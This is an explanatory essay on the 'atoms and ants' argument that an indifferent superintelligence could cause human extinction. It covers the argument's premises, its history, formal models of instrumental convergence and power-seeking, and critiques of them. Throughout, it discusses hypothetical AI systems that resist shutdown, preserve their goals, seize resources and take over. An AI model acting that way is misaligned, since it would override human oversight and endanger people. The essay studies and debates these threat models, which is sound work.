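# Could a superintelligence wipe out humanity without hating it? The argument from atoms and ants

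## What the argument says and where it comes from

The argument from atoms and ants is about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its conclusion is that a superintelligence could cause human extinction without any hostility towards people. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything, from science to social skills. Nobody has built one so far.

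The argument compares a superintelligence to a construction firm that pours concrete over an ant colony. The firm has nothing against ants, but the colony has no place in its plans and the ants are too weak to change them. On this argument, humans would be in the same position with a superintelligence whose goals gave them no weight. Such a system would be a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. It would be indifferent, with no preference either way about whether humans live. Indifference is different from hostility, and also from slight concern, which is a very small preference that humans survive. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between indifference and slight concern.

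An indifferent superintelligence could kill people to remove an obstacle, to use them as a resource, or as a by-product of other activity. *The Problem* (2025) describes all three routes. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. People are an obstacle because they might switch the AI off, or build a second superintelligence with different goals. They are a resource because their air, water, sunlight, food and bodies are matter or energy that would help with almost any other project. They could die as a by-product if self-replicating machinery spread fast enough. MIRI thinks the waste and heat from such an industry could easily make Earth uninhabitable within a few months, even if the AI were too powerful to see humans as a threat.

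The ant comparison fits the by-product route best, since the builders need not think about ants at all. It fits the obstacle route badly, because no builder worries that ants will produce a rival builder. Nate Soares (2023) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a humanity which had just made one superintelligence could make another. Human cleverness therefore gives the AI a motive to kill us, though it might look like a protection.

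### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI can override human resistance.
2. Its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, give humans no weight.
3. More matter, energy or security would serve those goals.
4. Taking what humans live on gains the AI more than it costs.
5. Nothing else, such as trade with humans, makes sparing them worthwhile.

If all five hold, the AI takes what humans need and humans die. A small inequality makes the structure plain. Measure everything by how far it advances the AI's own goals. Let *c* be the cost of sparing, which is what the AI gives up in resources, time or security by leaving humans alive. Let *w* be the value it places on human survival as such, and *b* any benefit it gets from living humans, their labour for instance. An AI that can do as it likes will let humans die when

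*c* > *w* + *b*

Premise 1 means that the AI's choice decides the outcome. Premise 2 sets *w* at zero. Premises 3 and 4 make *c* greater than zero, and premise 5 keeps *b* below *c*. Because the right-hand side is zero, the conclusion follows even if *c* is tiny. This also makes the argument fragile, because a very small *w* reverses the result if *c* is even smaller.

If any one premise is false, humans may survive. The chess program Stockfish, an example from MIRI, keeps capturing pieces without hating them, but it harms nobody because it has no power beyond the board. A dangerous AI would need power over the world. To defend premise 1, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. MIRI estimates that they would make about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. It grants that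 experiments would not speed up by the same factor, so the figure measures thinking more than finished technology.

Premise 2 fails if the AI cares about people. Soares gives horses as an example. Cars made most of them economically useless, and the remaining ones are alive because some humans enjoy having them. Premise 3 could fail for an AI with a modest goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It might need little more than the beach, although it could use more resources to recount the sand and become more certain of the total. Premise 4 fails if the AI would lose more from the effort or delay of taking Earth apart than it would gain from the materials.

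Premise 5 fails if living humans are useful enough to the AI. They might be, because under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law stops protecting the weaker party once the stronger gains more by overpowering it. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. MIRI is right about the law, since Ricardo compared trade with no trade, not with seizure. But whether the AI would gain more from seizure depends on the quantities involved, so premise 5 needs some estimate of what the AI would lose by sparing humans. Trade is also not the only possible benefit of sparing them. One commenter on Soares's post mentioned the scientific value of humans, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond to their destruction.

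### Intelligence, goals and paperclips

Premises 2 and 3 rest on the ideas of final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final goal. For example, a student may sit an exam only to become a doctor.

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom formulated it in 2012, is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point is a possible agent. The thesis depends on what he means by "intelligence", which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill doesn't determine which ends an agent pursues.

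Bostrom has several answers to a common first objection, that a sufficiently intelligent being would find out what is right and then do it. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning moral truths would not by itself change what a machine pursues. Bostrom's case does not depend on Hume, however. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but observes that the man could still be superb at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move every fully rational agent, a machine could plan brilliantly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

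All this shows that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, but not that one is likely. Bostrom himself describes two ways a superintelligence might end up with goals that humans could predict and perhaps share. Competent designers might build the goals in, or the system might inherit them from a copied human brain. Orthogonality therefore removes one reason for rejecting premise 2 without giving any reason to accept it.

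The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which appears twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He first uses it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later, he describes an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not mention anybody dying in that passage, but the reader can infer it because people live on Earth.

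The argument uses instrumental convergence to explain why a machine that only values paperclips would behave like a conqueror. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones. Bostrom reasons that many intelligent agents will probably pursue things that raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Staying in operation is one, because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around. Keeping the same final goal is another, because a paperclip-making AI that came to prefer staples would make fewer paperclips, which is a loss by its present standard. Acquiring resources is a third, because more metal allows an AI to make more paperclips, and more energy allows it to compute more digits of pi.

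The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published the underlying idea in 2008, describing "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would show unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people have no drive to file tax returns but file them because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Agents pursue instrumental goals for the same kind of reason. The thesis is a claim about many agents and situations, so it allows exceptions. It does not cover how much Earth's share of the available resources would matter to an AI that could reach the rest, which is the subject of premise 4.

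Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has used both theses as a test for sceptics. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan a numbered list of statements and asked which ones Caplan denied. One was that a paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost because the maximiser could make paperclips from your atoms. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the rest of the orthogonality premise too full of jargon to judge.

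### From a mailing list to a book

The dispute over atoms is older than the famous sentence about them, and Yudkowsky began on a different side. In February 1999, writing on an internet mailing list, he doubted that superintelligences would have goals at all and called goal systems "non-essential artifacts" of the human mind. Bostrom (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, answered that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action. The later argument depends on this point, because a machine without goals would have no use for atoms.

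A month later another contributor, Billy Brown, argued that a rapidly self-improving machine would move on to exotic physics before anyone noticed, and said he could not see it caring about "its supply of atoms". Bostrom (1999) replied in two sentences on 27 March, in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He asked why not, and said that if the machine were better off with our atoms, "however slightly", we could all be dead unless we had been wise enough to make sure it was ethical. His reply contains premises 2, 3 and 4 in compressed form.

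Brown (1999) returned to the same thread two days later with two objections. He wrote that a superintelligence would invent its own ethics and was more likely than humans to get ethics right, though he left open whether its morals would agree with ours. His main objection was that moving matter is slow, and a mind running 10¹² times faster than a human one would find the wait unbearable. At that speed, one day is equivalent to nearly three billion years of human thought. He argued that the machine might turn a few cubic metres of Earth into a computer, but would then leave for an engineered reality of its own or a place with extreme physical conditions, such as the surface of a neutron star.

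Brown's point about speed is a serious objection to premise 4, because it means taking Earth apart would have a real drawback for the AI. But the AI's impatience would not reliably protect humanity, since it could leave simpler machines behind to process the bulk matter it finds tedious. On energy, Soares similarly argues that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the living things on Earth. Brown's reply works only if the AI has no use for what it leaves behind, or if fetching it would take more resources than it would yield.

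By the middle of the next decade, Yudkowsky had come to think that goals were the whole problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The example was close to a real proposal. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested building the recognition of human happiness into superintelligent machines as their values. When Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes in June 2006, Hibbard (2006) complained about how it treated his idea. Yudkowsky (2006) defended his criticism on 6 June in *Re: Two draft papers*.

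The atoms sentence comes from that chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." (Yudkowsky, 2006). It goes back at least to the draft of 31 August 2006, and the Korean translation of the chapter has the same date. People often date the sentence to 2008, the year given on Yudkowsky's website for the finished volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Soares quotes it slightly differently, with "made of atoms".

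Just before the slogan, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system unopposed. The slogan therefore assumes premise 1. It also covers only the resource route, so a reader who sees it alone could think the whole argument depends on human bodies being useful, which is its least plausible part. The chapter opens with a long warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human motives to things without evidence.

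The anthill example appeared in October 2015, when two physicists used it at almost the same time. Stephen Hawking wrote, in answers to questions on Reddit, that the real risk from AI "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project probably doesn't hate ants, he wrote, but if the water will flood an anthill, too bad for the ants. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) republished his answers on 12 October. Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the same story in a Scientific American interview, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, which accompanied a column in the magazine's October issue.

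The two versions are too alike to be a coincidence. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. Magazine interviews usually take place some weeks before the issue date, so Tegmark probably had the image before Hawking, or at least no later, but the two texts don't prove the order. The dam changed the emphasis, because the ants in this story die because of where they live, and nobody wants anything from them, not even their atoms. The story is also milder than the conclusion people draw from it, since a reservoir drowns an anthill but doesn't wipe out the species.

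In 2025 the argument reached a general readership through Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its extinction story, technology advances to the limits of physics. On the book's website, under *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the particular technologies speculative but say it is easier to predict that technology will come close to physical limits. MIRI's introduction of the same year, written independently of the book, replaces the ants with the crabgrass at a construction site. It leaves the logic of 1999 unchanged and adds a case that an AI built by present methods would be indifferent.

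### Two claims and two outcomes

That addition separates two claims that readers of the slogan easily confuse. The conditional claim is that if a superintelligence were wholly indifferent to humans, it would kill them. The full claim is that a superintelligence would in fact be indifferent, and so would kill them. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book states the full claim, but Soares's 2023 post defends only the conditional one. When commenters pressed him, he acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the full claim needs a further argument that AI is not likely to care about us at all. He believes that argument but did not make it in the post.

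MIRI argues that training shapes what a system does but gives its makers little control over what it ends up pursuing. In its view, the system acquires unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal, much as evolution selected for reproductive success and produced creatures that like sugar. MIRI then reasons that most possible goals would be very bad for humans. This second claim depends on the first, because developers do not draw goals at random from all possible goals. The number of bad goals shows little until somebody has shown that training fails to steer towards the good ones.

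Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed Soares's emphasis in a long comment. He thought sparing humans would require an AI to give up so little that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh it, so the crux is whether the AI would care about humans even slightly. He considered death through pure indifference possible but less likely than several other ways for an AI takeover to end in mass killing. Takeover here means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. To win a war against one another, AI systems might seize what humans need. A fairly weak system might find that killing people is its only reliable way to keep control. Some systems might want something specific that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre, rather than resources in general. These dangers would remain even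 if the argument from indifference failed.

Extinction, in which every human dies, is also distinct from disempowerment, in which humans survive without control of their future. A misaligned AI that satisfied premises 1 and 3 would have the means and a motive to take over, which is enough for disempowerment. The argument needs the remaining premises to reach extinction, because an AI with a slight concern for humans could run the world for its own purposes and still leave them a reserve to live in.

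Soares regards the difference between extinction and survival with a small future as secondary, because in either case humanity loses nearly everything it might have made of the universe. He did not claim to be highly confident that humans would be denied some small future, on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and compared loose talk of certain death to climate activists' claims that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares accepted that he should not say "humanity will die" if he means that humanity will live on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, though he gave that outcome a low probability.

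## Mathematical models of an agent indifferent to where humans live

Several of the premises compare quantities, so a mathematical model can show what follows from them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built such a model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a paper for a workshop on AI, ethics and society. They were answering critics such as the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They admit that the theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The model still lets readers see which assumptions the conclusion needs.

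### A universe divided into regions

The model has one agent and a universe of *n* regions, where each region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action and the region's current state together determine its next state. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources assigned there. Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include energy and matter, but also techniques for turning one material into another and the spacecraft the agent needs to act in distant regions.

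The agent judges a plan only by the state in which the universe ends up. Its utility, a number for how good that state is by its own standard, has one term for each region:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent picks a plan with the highest total among those available. It is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is the same number for every state of that region. If humans live there, the total is the same whether they flourish or die, as premise 2 requires. Anything the agent does in such a region is purely instrumental.

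### Cheap lunches

Let *N*ᵢ(*R*, *a*, *s*) stand for the resources that come out of region *i* when the agent puts in resources *R* and takes action *a* in state *s*. Four definitions follow:

- A null action produces nothing new, so *N*ᵢ(*R*, *a*, *s*) ⊆ *R*: whatever comes out was already in *R*.
- An action preserves resources if *N*ᵢ(*R*, *a*, *s*) ⊇ *R*: everything that went in comes out again, perhaps with more.
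- A cheap lunch is a series of resource-preserving actions in one region, at least one of which is not null.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires every step to return what it used. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it borrows only resources that the plan leaves idle.

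The lemma applies when a plan takes only null actions in region *i* and the agent is indifferent to that region. Adding a compatible cheap lunch there then gives another workable plan with the same utility. The proof goes step by step through time. The lunch uses idle resources and returns them at once, so the pool is never smaller than it would have been, and the agent can still do everything it planned elsewhere.

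Theorem 1 follows directly. If a cheap lunch in region *i* is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan has a non-null action in that region. This is a weak result, since a plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good, and so far an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer either.

Theorem 2 explains why. Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve outside region *i* without taking anything from it. If a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* would provide the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than *u*, then every optimal plan has a non-null action in region *i*. This is because a plan with only null actions there gets nothing new from the region, so it can achieve at most *u* outside it.

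Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares somewhat about the state of region *i*. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the largest difference that this state can make to the agent's utility. If the better plan is worth more than *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ, every optimal plan still exploits the region. This matches the earlier inequality *c* > *w* + *b* with *b* set to zero, where *c* corresponds to the gain elsewhere and Δ*u*ᵢ is the most that *w* could be.

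All three theorems are about non-null actions, and taking a non-null action is a much weaker condition than killing everyone. An agent that put up one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy Theorem 2 as fully as one that dismantled the planet. Getting from exploitation to extinction requires the further premise that the best plan takes things people cannot live without.

### A worked example with two regions

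Suppose the universe has a factory region and a human region. The agent wants paperclips in the factory, and each clip takes one unit of energy. It starts with 10 units and can either strip the human region completely or leave it alone. Stripping takes 4 units and returns 10.

If the agent spares the humans, it makes 10 clips. If it strips their region, it has 10 − 4 + 10 = 16 units and makes 16 clips. An indifferent agent therefore strips the region, killing everyone, because this yields six more paperclips. If stripping returns only 3 units, the total falls to 9 and the best plan is to leave the region alone. The agent is still indifferent to the humans, who survive because stripping their region would use more units than it returns.

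Changing other numbers, one at a time, gives different results:

| Change to the example | Value if spared | Value if stripped | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | Strip |
| Stripping returns 3 units | 10 | 9 | Spare |
| The agent starts with 1,000,000 units | 1,000,000 | 1,000,006 | Strip |
| The factory has room for only 10 clips | 10 | 10 | Either |
| The agent values an intact human region at 7 clips | 17 | 16 | Spare |

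The case with a million units is the answer to Tipler. Abundant resources elsewhere don't protect the humans, because the agent can take those and the humans' resources too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects an indifferent AI to ignore us has to show that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, since the biosphere is rich in energy. But the example also shows how little the agent may gain. With a million clips available anyway, six more are a gain of 0.0006 per cent, and any drawback worth more than six clips would reverse the decision.

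The full factory shows why it matters whether the agent's goal has a limit. Once the agent has all the clips it can use, more energy is worthless to it, and the condition of Theorem 2 fails. The humans are still not safe, because stripping their region is tied for best and the model has no rule for breaking ties.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their own example, the Bit Universe, in which the agent destroys nearly everything. Each region is a row of *m* cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently leaves an X. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Each region has a weight, and the agent tries to maximise the weighted number of 1s.

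If the human region has weight zero and the other regions together contain at least *m* zeros at the start, every optimal plan burns all the human cells or all but one. For example, if the human region is the row 1 0 1 and the only other region is the row 0 0 0, the agent burns the human row and uses the three units of energy to make the other row 1 1 1.

The general proof starts from the assumption that an optimal plan left two human cells unburned. If a 0 remains outside the human region, the agent could have burned one of the two cells to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains there, the agent must have burned some cell outside the human region, because the human cells it burned could not have supplied enough resources to convert all the zeros. It could instead have burned one of the two remaining human cells and used the other to make sure the outside cell ended as a 1. In both cases a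 better plan exists, so the original plan was not optimal.

Giving the human region a positive weight may not save it. The agent still ends up burning every cell there or setting it to 1, with at most one exception. It burns the region for fuel if the weight is low and fills it with 1s if the weight is high, which also destroys what the humans needed if that was the pattern 1 0 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that a powerful agent of this kind would probably not satisfy human preferences, which are complicated and independent of the agent's.

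Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, correctly objects that the claim about human preferences goes beyond the theorems. The agent in the example cares about 1s, which happen to be where people live. If its utility were highest for the pattern 1 0 1 and the weight were large enough, it would leave the humans as they are. The example therefore shows that an AI can care a great deal about something in our region without caring about us. We can conclude little from it about an AI that cares slightly about human survival itself.

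The model also allows for trade if it brings the agent more than force would, the same condition as in MIRI's reply about comparative advantage. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this condition against Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that powerful machines would behave ethically because cooperation would benefit them. They accept the argument as long as the machine is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. Suppose, in the paperclip example, that humans would hand over 7 units of energy for something that uses none of the agent's resources. Trade would then yield 17 clips, compared with 16 from stripping the region. But the model has a last step and no penalty for betrayal, so if the region still had something left to take, the agent could trade first and strip it afterwards.

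### What the model leaves out

The agent always finds the best plan, which makes it more or less omniscient. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could do this, but argue that a system which only approximates such an agent would strip the same regions if it could work out how. That is plausible for a system that does approximate maximisation, but we cannot use their model to predict when a limited system would begin to behave like this.

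The model also simplifies by treating regions as separate. What happens in one region can affect another only through the pool of resources, so waste heat from a factory can never reach people in the next one. This rules out extinction caused by by-products of the agent's activity. More realistic physics would be worse for humans in this respect, because activity in regions where they don't live could kill them.

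The humans in the model never act. They are part of a region's state, and any resistance can be represented only as an increase in the resources needed for extraction. They can't threaten to switch the agent off, and no rival AI can punish it or offer it an alliance. The model therefore also leaves out the obstacle route, and it assumes premise 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can handle other agents only by assuming that their agent can predict the outcomes of its actions when those others are present.

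When utility depends only on the final state, delay does not reduce it, so Billy Brown's objection that moving matter would be unbearably slow for a fast mind does not apply. Thorstad describes the agent as adding up utility over every step, and in that version a slow extraction could lose more utility than it gained. Scoring only the final state also makes the agent indifferent to how it gets there, so a promise broken along the way makes no difference unless it affects the final state.

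The lemma assumes that extra resources never hurt the agent, since it can leave them unused without any loss. But real stockpiles need storage and guards. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that even having more options can be a burden, because choosing among them takes more deliberation and having them may make others resentful.

*Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a plain-language account of the model, said that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved instrumental convergence. One reader objected that instrumental convergence is not a mathematical fact and so cannot be proved. The reader wrote that one can only build toy models in which it happens, then ask how much the result depends on the details and how closely the model resembles reality. The author agreed. The reader still expected the effect to appear in many other toy models and to matter in the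 real world.

### Would most goals lead to power-seeking?

The regional model assumes an indifferent agent, so it can't show that an AI is likely to be one. Thorstad makes this objection, arguing that no theorem is needed to show that agents who care nothing for humanity will treat it badly, just as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. His objection works against the wider argument he is addressing, that agents with many kinds of goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. It doesn't refute the conditional claim that an AI would treat humanity badly if it were indifferent.

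He also notes that somebody has to set the weight on the human region. He says designers would naturally make it large, and could easily do so, and that the agent would then move resources into our region from elsewhere. The Bit Universe gives one reason to doubt this, because a large weight on the wrong feature would not protect us. Another reason is MIRI's view that training gives developers little control over goals. If MIRI is right, developers have no such weight to set, but the theorems provide no evidence for MIRI's view.

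In one of the simple fixes Thorstad suggests, an agent estimates the probability that humans would judge an act non-catastrophic and multiplies the act's utility by it. In the paperclip example, suppose this probability is 1 per cent for stripping the human region and 99 per cent for sparing it. Stripping is then worth 0.16 and sparing 9.9, so the agent spares the humans. But if stripping produced a million clips, it would be worth 10,000 even after the reduction. His other version avoids this problem by having the agent rule out every act whose probability is below a threshold. Both versions assume that developers can install the rule and that the AI estimates human judgement honestly.

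In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt to say something about most goals. Their agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much future rewards count. They define the power of a state as roughly the average reward that the agent could go on to collect from there, taken over the possible reward functions:

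Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the value of the best policy starting in state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because power concerns the future. The fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proved that states with more options give an agent at least as much power for most reward functions, and that moving towards such states tends to be optimal. "Most" here means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. For example, a patient agent might be able either to shut down for good or to enter a room where it can settle in one of two places. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final positions in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does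 best to stay on.

Turner and colleagues also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources, leaving less for everyone else. Thorstad replies that this does not follow from the theorems. He argues that an agent might keep its options open in order to save whales, and that wanting to keep some options does not imply wanting so many that humanity loses control.

His best objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a sealed network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland offers ten places to settle and the room still offers two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues accept this, the danger has an easy remedy. If they reply that a clever agent would see that the dream states are much alike, they can no longer draw conclusions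 from the number of states. The second reply seems better, and it shows that the count depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, returns to the theorem of Turner and colleagues and argues that shuffled rewards tell us little about what an agent will do. An agent acts on the values it has, so it has no reason to stay on just because most rearrangements of those values would favour staying on. The number of such rearrangements would matter if small changes in training could easily have produced them, but the theorem does not support that claim about training.

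In the same paper he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a modern system does not take a badly worded goal literally. It is weak evidence about motives, because Bostrom's point was that a machine can understand morality without being moved by it, and a reply in conversation is a poor test of what a system would do with real power.

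*The Veto Variable* (2026) is more sympathetic to the theorems but careful about how far they apply. It says researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in restricted settings, such as optimal policies and small simulated worlds, and leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. If so, a theorem about optimal policies does not carry over directly to trained systems.

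### Random desires

Gallow concedes a lot to defenders of instrumental convergence but still finds less of it than they claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia about whose desires we know nothing. He represents this ignorance by assigning each possible world a desirability at random, independently of the others and with the same average for all. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would gain her resources or keep her alive.

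With three or more acts to choose from, a bias appears towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by the magnitude of an act's probabilities:

‖*P*‖ = √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

An act certain to bring about one world has magnitude 1, while an act equally likely to lead to any of four worlds has magnitude 1/2. If the random desires follow a normal distribution, acts with a higher magnitude are more likely to be Sia's favourite. Good and bad worlds tend to cancel out in an uncertain act, so its expected value is rarely extreme. For the same reason, the more certain acts are also more likely to be Sia's least favourite.

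Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that offer more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the bias towards keeping desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. Similarly, an AI that wants only to fetch a pint of milk quickly would lose time by first acquiring the world's resources. Sharadin (2024) considers two accounts of what it means for an act to promote a goal, and argues that either one undermines the alarming conclusion of convergence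 arguments.

These results conflict less with the regional model than they appear to. Under Gallow's normal distribution, the probability that Sia is exactly indifferent to what happens to humans is zero. She has some random preference about every detail of our lives, which may be for or against us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume the indifference that Gallow's method almost never produces. Neither approach obviously describes real systems. An agent that only wants to make paperclips would be indifferent to most of the world, unlike Sia, but nobody has shown that training produces goals that simple.

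### How much of the claim survives

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of convergence. He describes an agent's situation by the lotteries the agent can choose between, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If that situation also lets the agent improve on every lottery in every direction, an agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes chooses it with probability 1.

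He applies this to survival. A living agent can always do nothing, so it can get whatever result it would have got by dying, and it has other options too. Gallow would reject this step because he thinks outcomes in real decisions include how they came about. On his view, being alive and idle is a different outcome from being dead, and Sia might prefer either. The disagreement depends on whether an agent cares only about results or also about its own actions. Tarsney accepts that an AI might be averse to seeking power, but replies that if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely, so a tendency towards power could remain on balance.

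His main reservation is that real options rarely include everything their alternatives offer. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. Which of two situations gives an agent more power can depend on what it wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other three can be certain of avoiding it in the first situation, but has only a 5/6 chance of avoiding it in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first situation and a 1/2 chance in the second.

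Tarsney concludes that convergence is partly true but may predict little, with one important exception. Almost any agent would want the power to bring about whatever it chooses with near certainty. If a future AI had a good chance of gaining such power, it might make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. If many AI systems and institutions kept one another in check, we could infer much less from the theorems. The argument from atoms and ants falls under the exception because of premise 1. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

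But power in Tarsney's sense need not come at anyone's expense. If very deferential friends order a pizza together, each of them could get any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over it at once. Conflict begins when they want different things and refuse to give way. Tarsney thinks power is then at least partly competitive, but he leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also have reason to take it from others.

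## Mathematical results on goals that leave out what humans need

The models so far start with an AI that has no interest in people, but others start with one built to serve people and trace the danger to what the builder left out of its goal. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so developers give an AI a proxy objective, a goal that only approximates what they want. An AI that pursues the proxy hard enough may sacrifice whatever the proxy omits.

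In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a system that optimises a function of *n* variables although its objective depends on only *k* of them. He wrote that such a system will often set the other variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Russell was contributing to an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay that treated fear of a machine takeover as a kind of religious myth.

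Suppose a self-driving car's objective includes only arrival time. The car can then arrive sooner by sacrificing its passengers' comfort and other people's safety, because driving gently and safely takes longer. If gentle driving were just as fast, the objective would not favor rough driving, so Russell's remark depends on a trade-off between what the objective includes and what it omits.

Two responses question how generally the remark applies. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that it is likely to be true when an AI maximises something, and so reaches values that would not occur naturally, but argues that it is less obviously true when a variable only has to take some plausible value. Modest targets are not automatically safe, as the paper's title suggests, because an AI can also go to great lengths to be certain it has met them. Bostrom's sand-counting AI,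 which might keep recounting the beach, is an example. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that an AI would push omitted variables to extremes only if it knew its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Knowledge of the environment matters a great deal in the more recent of the two models below, but an AI could find a harmful shortcut with much less than perfect knowledge.

### A proxy that omits something

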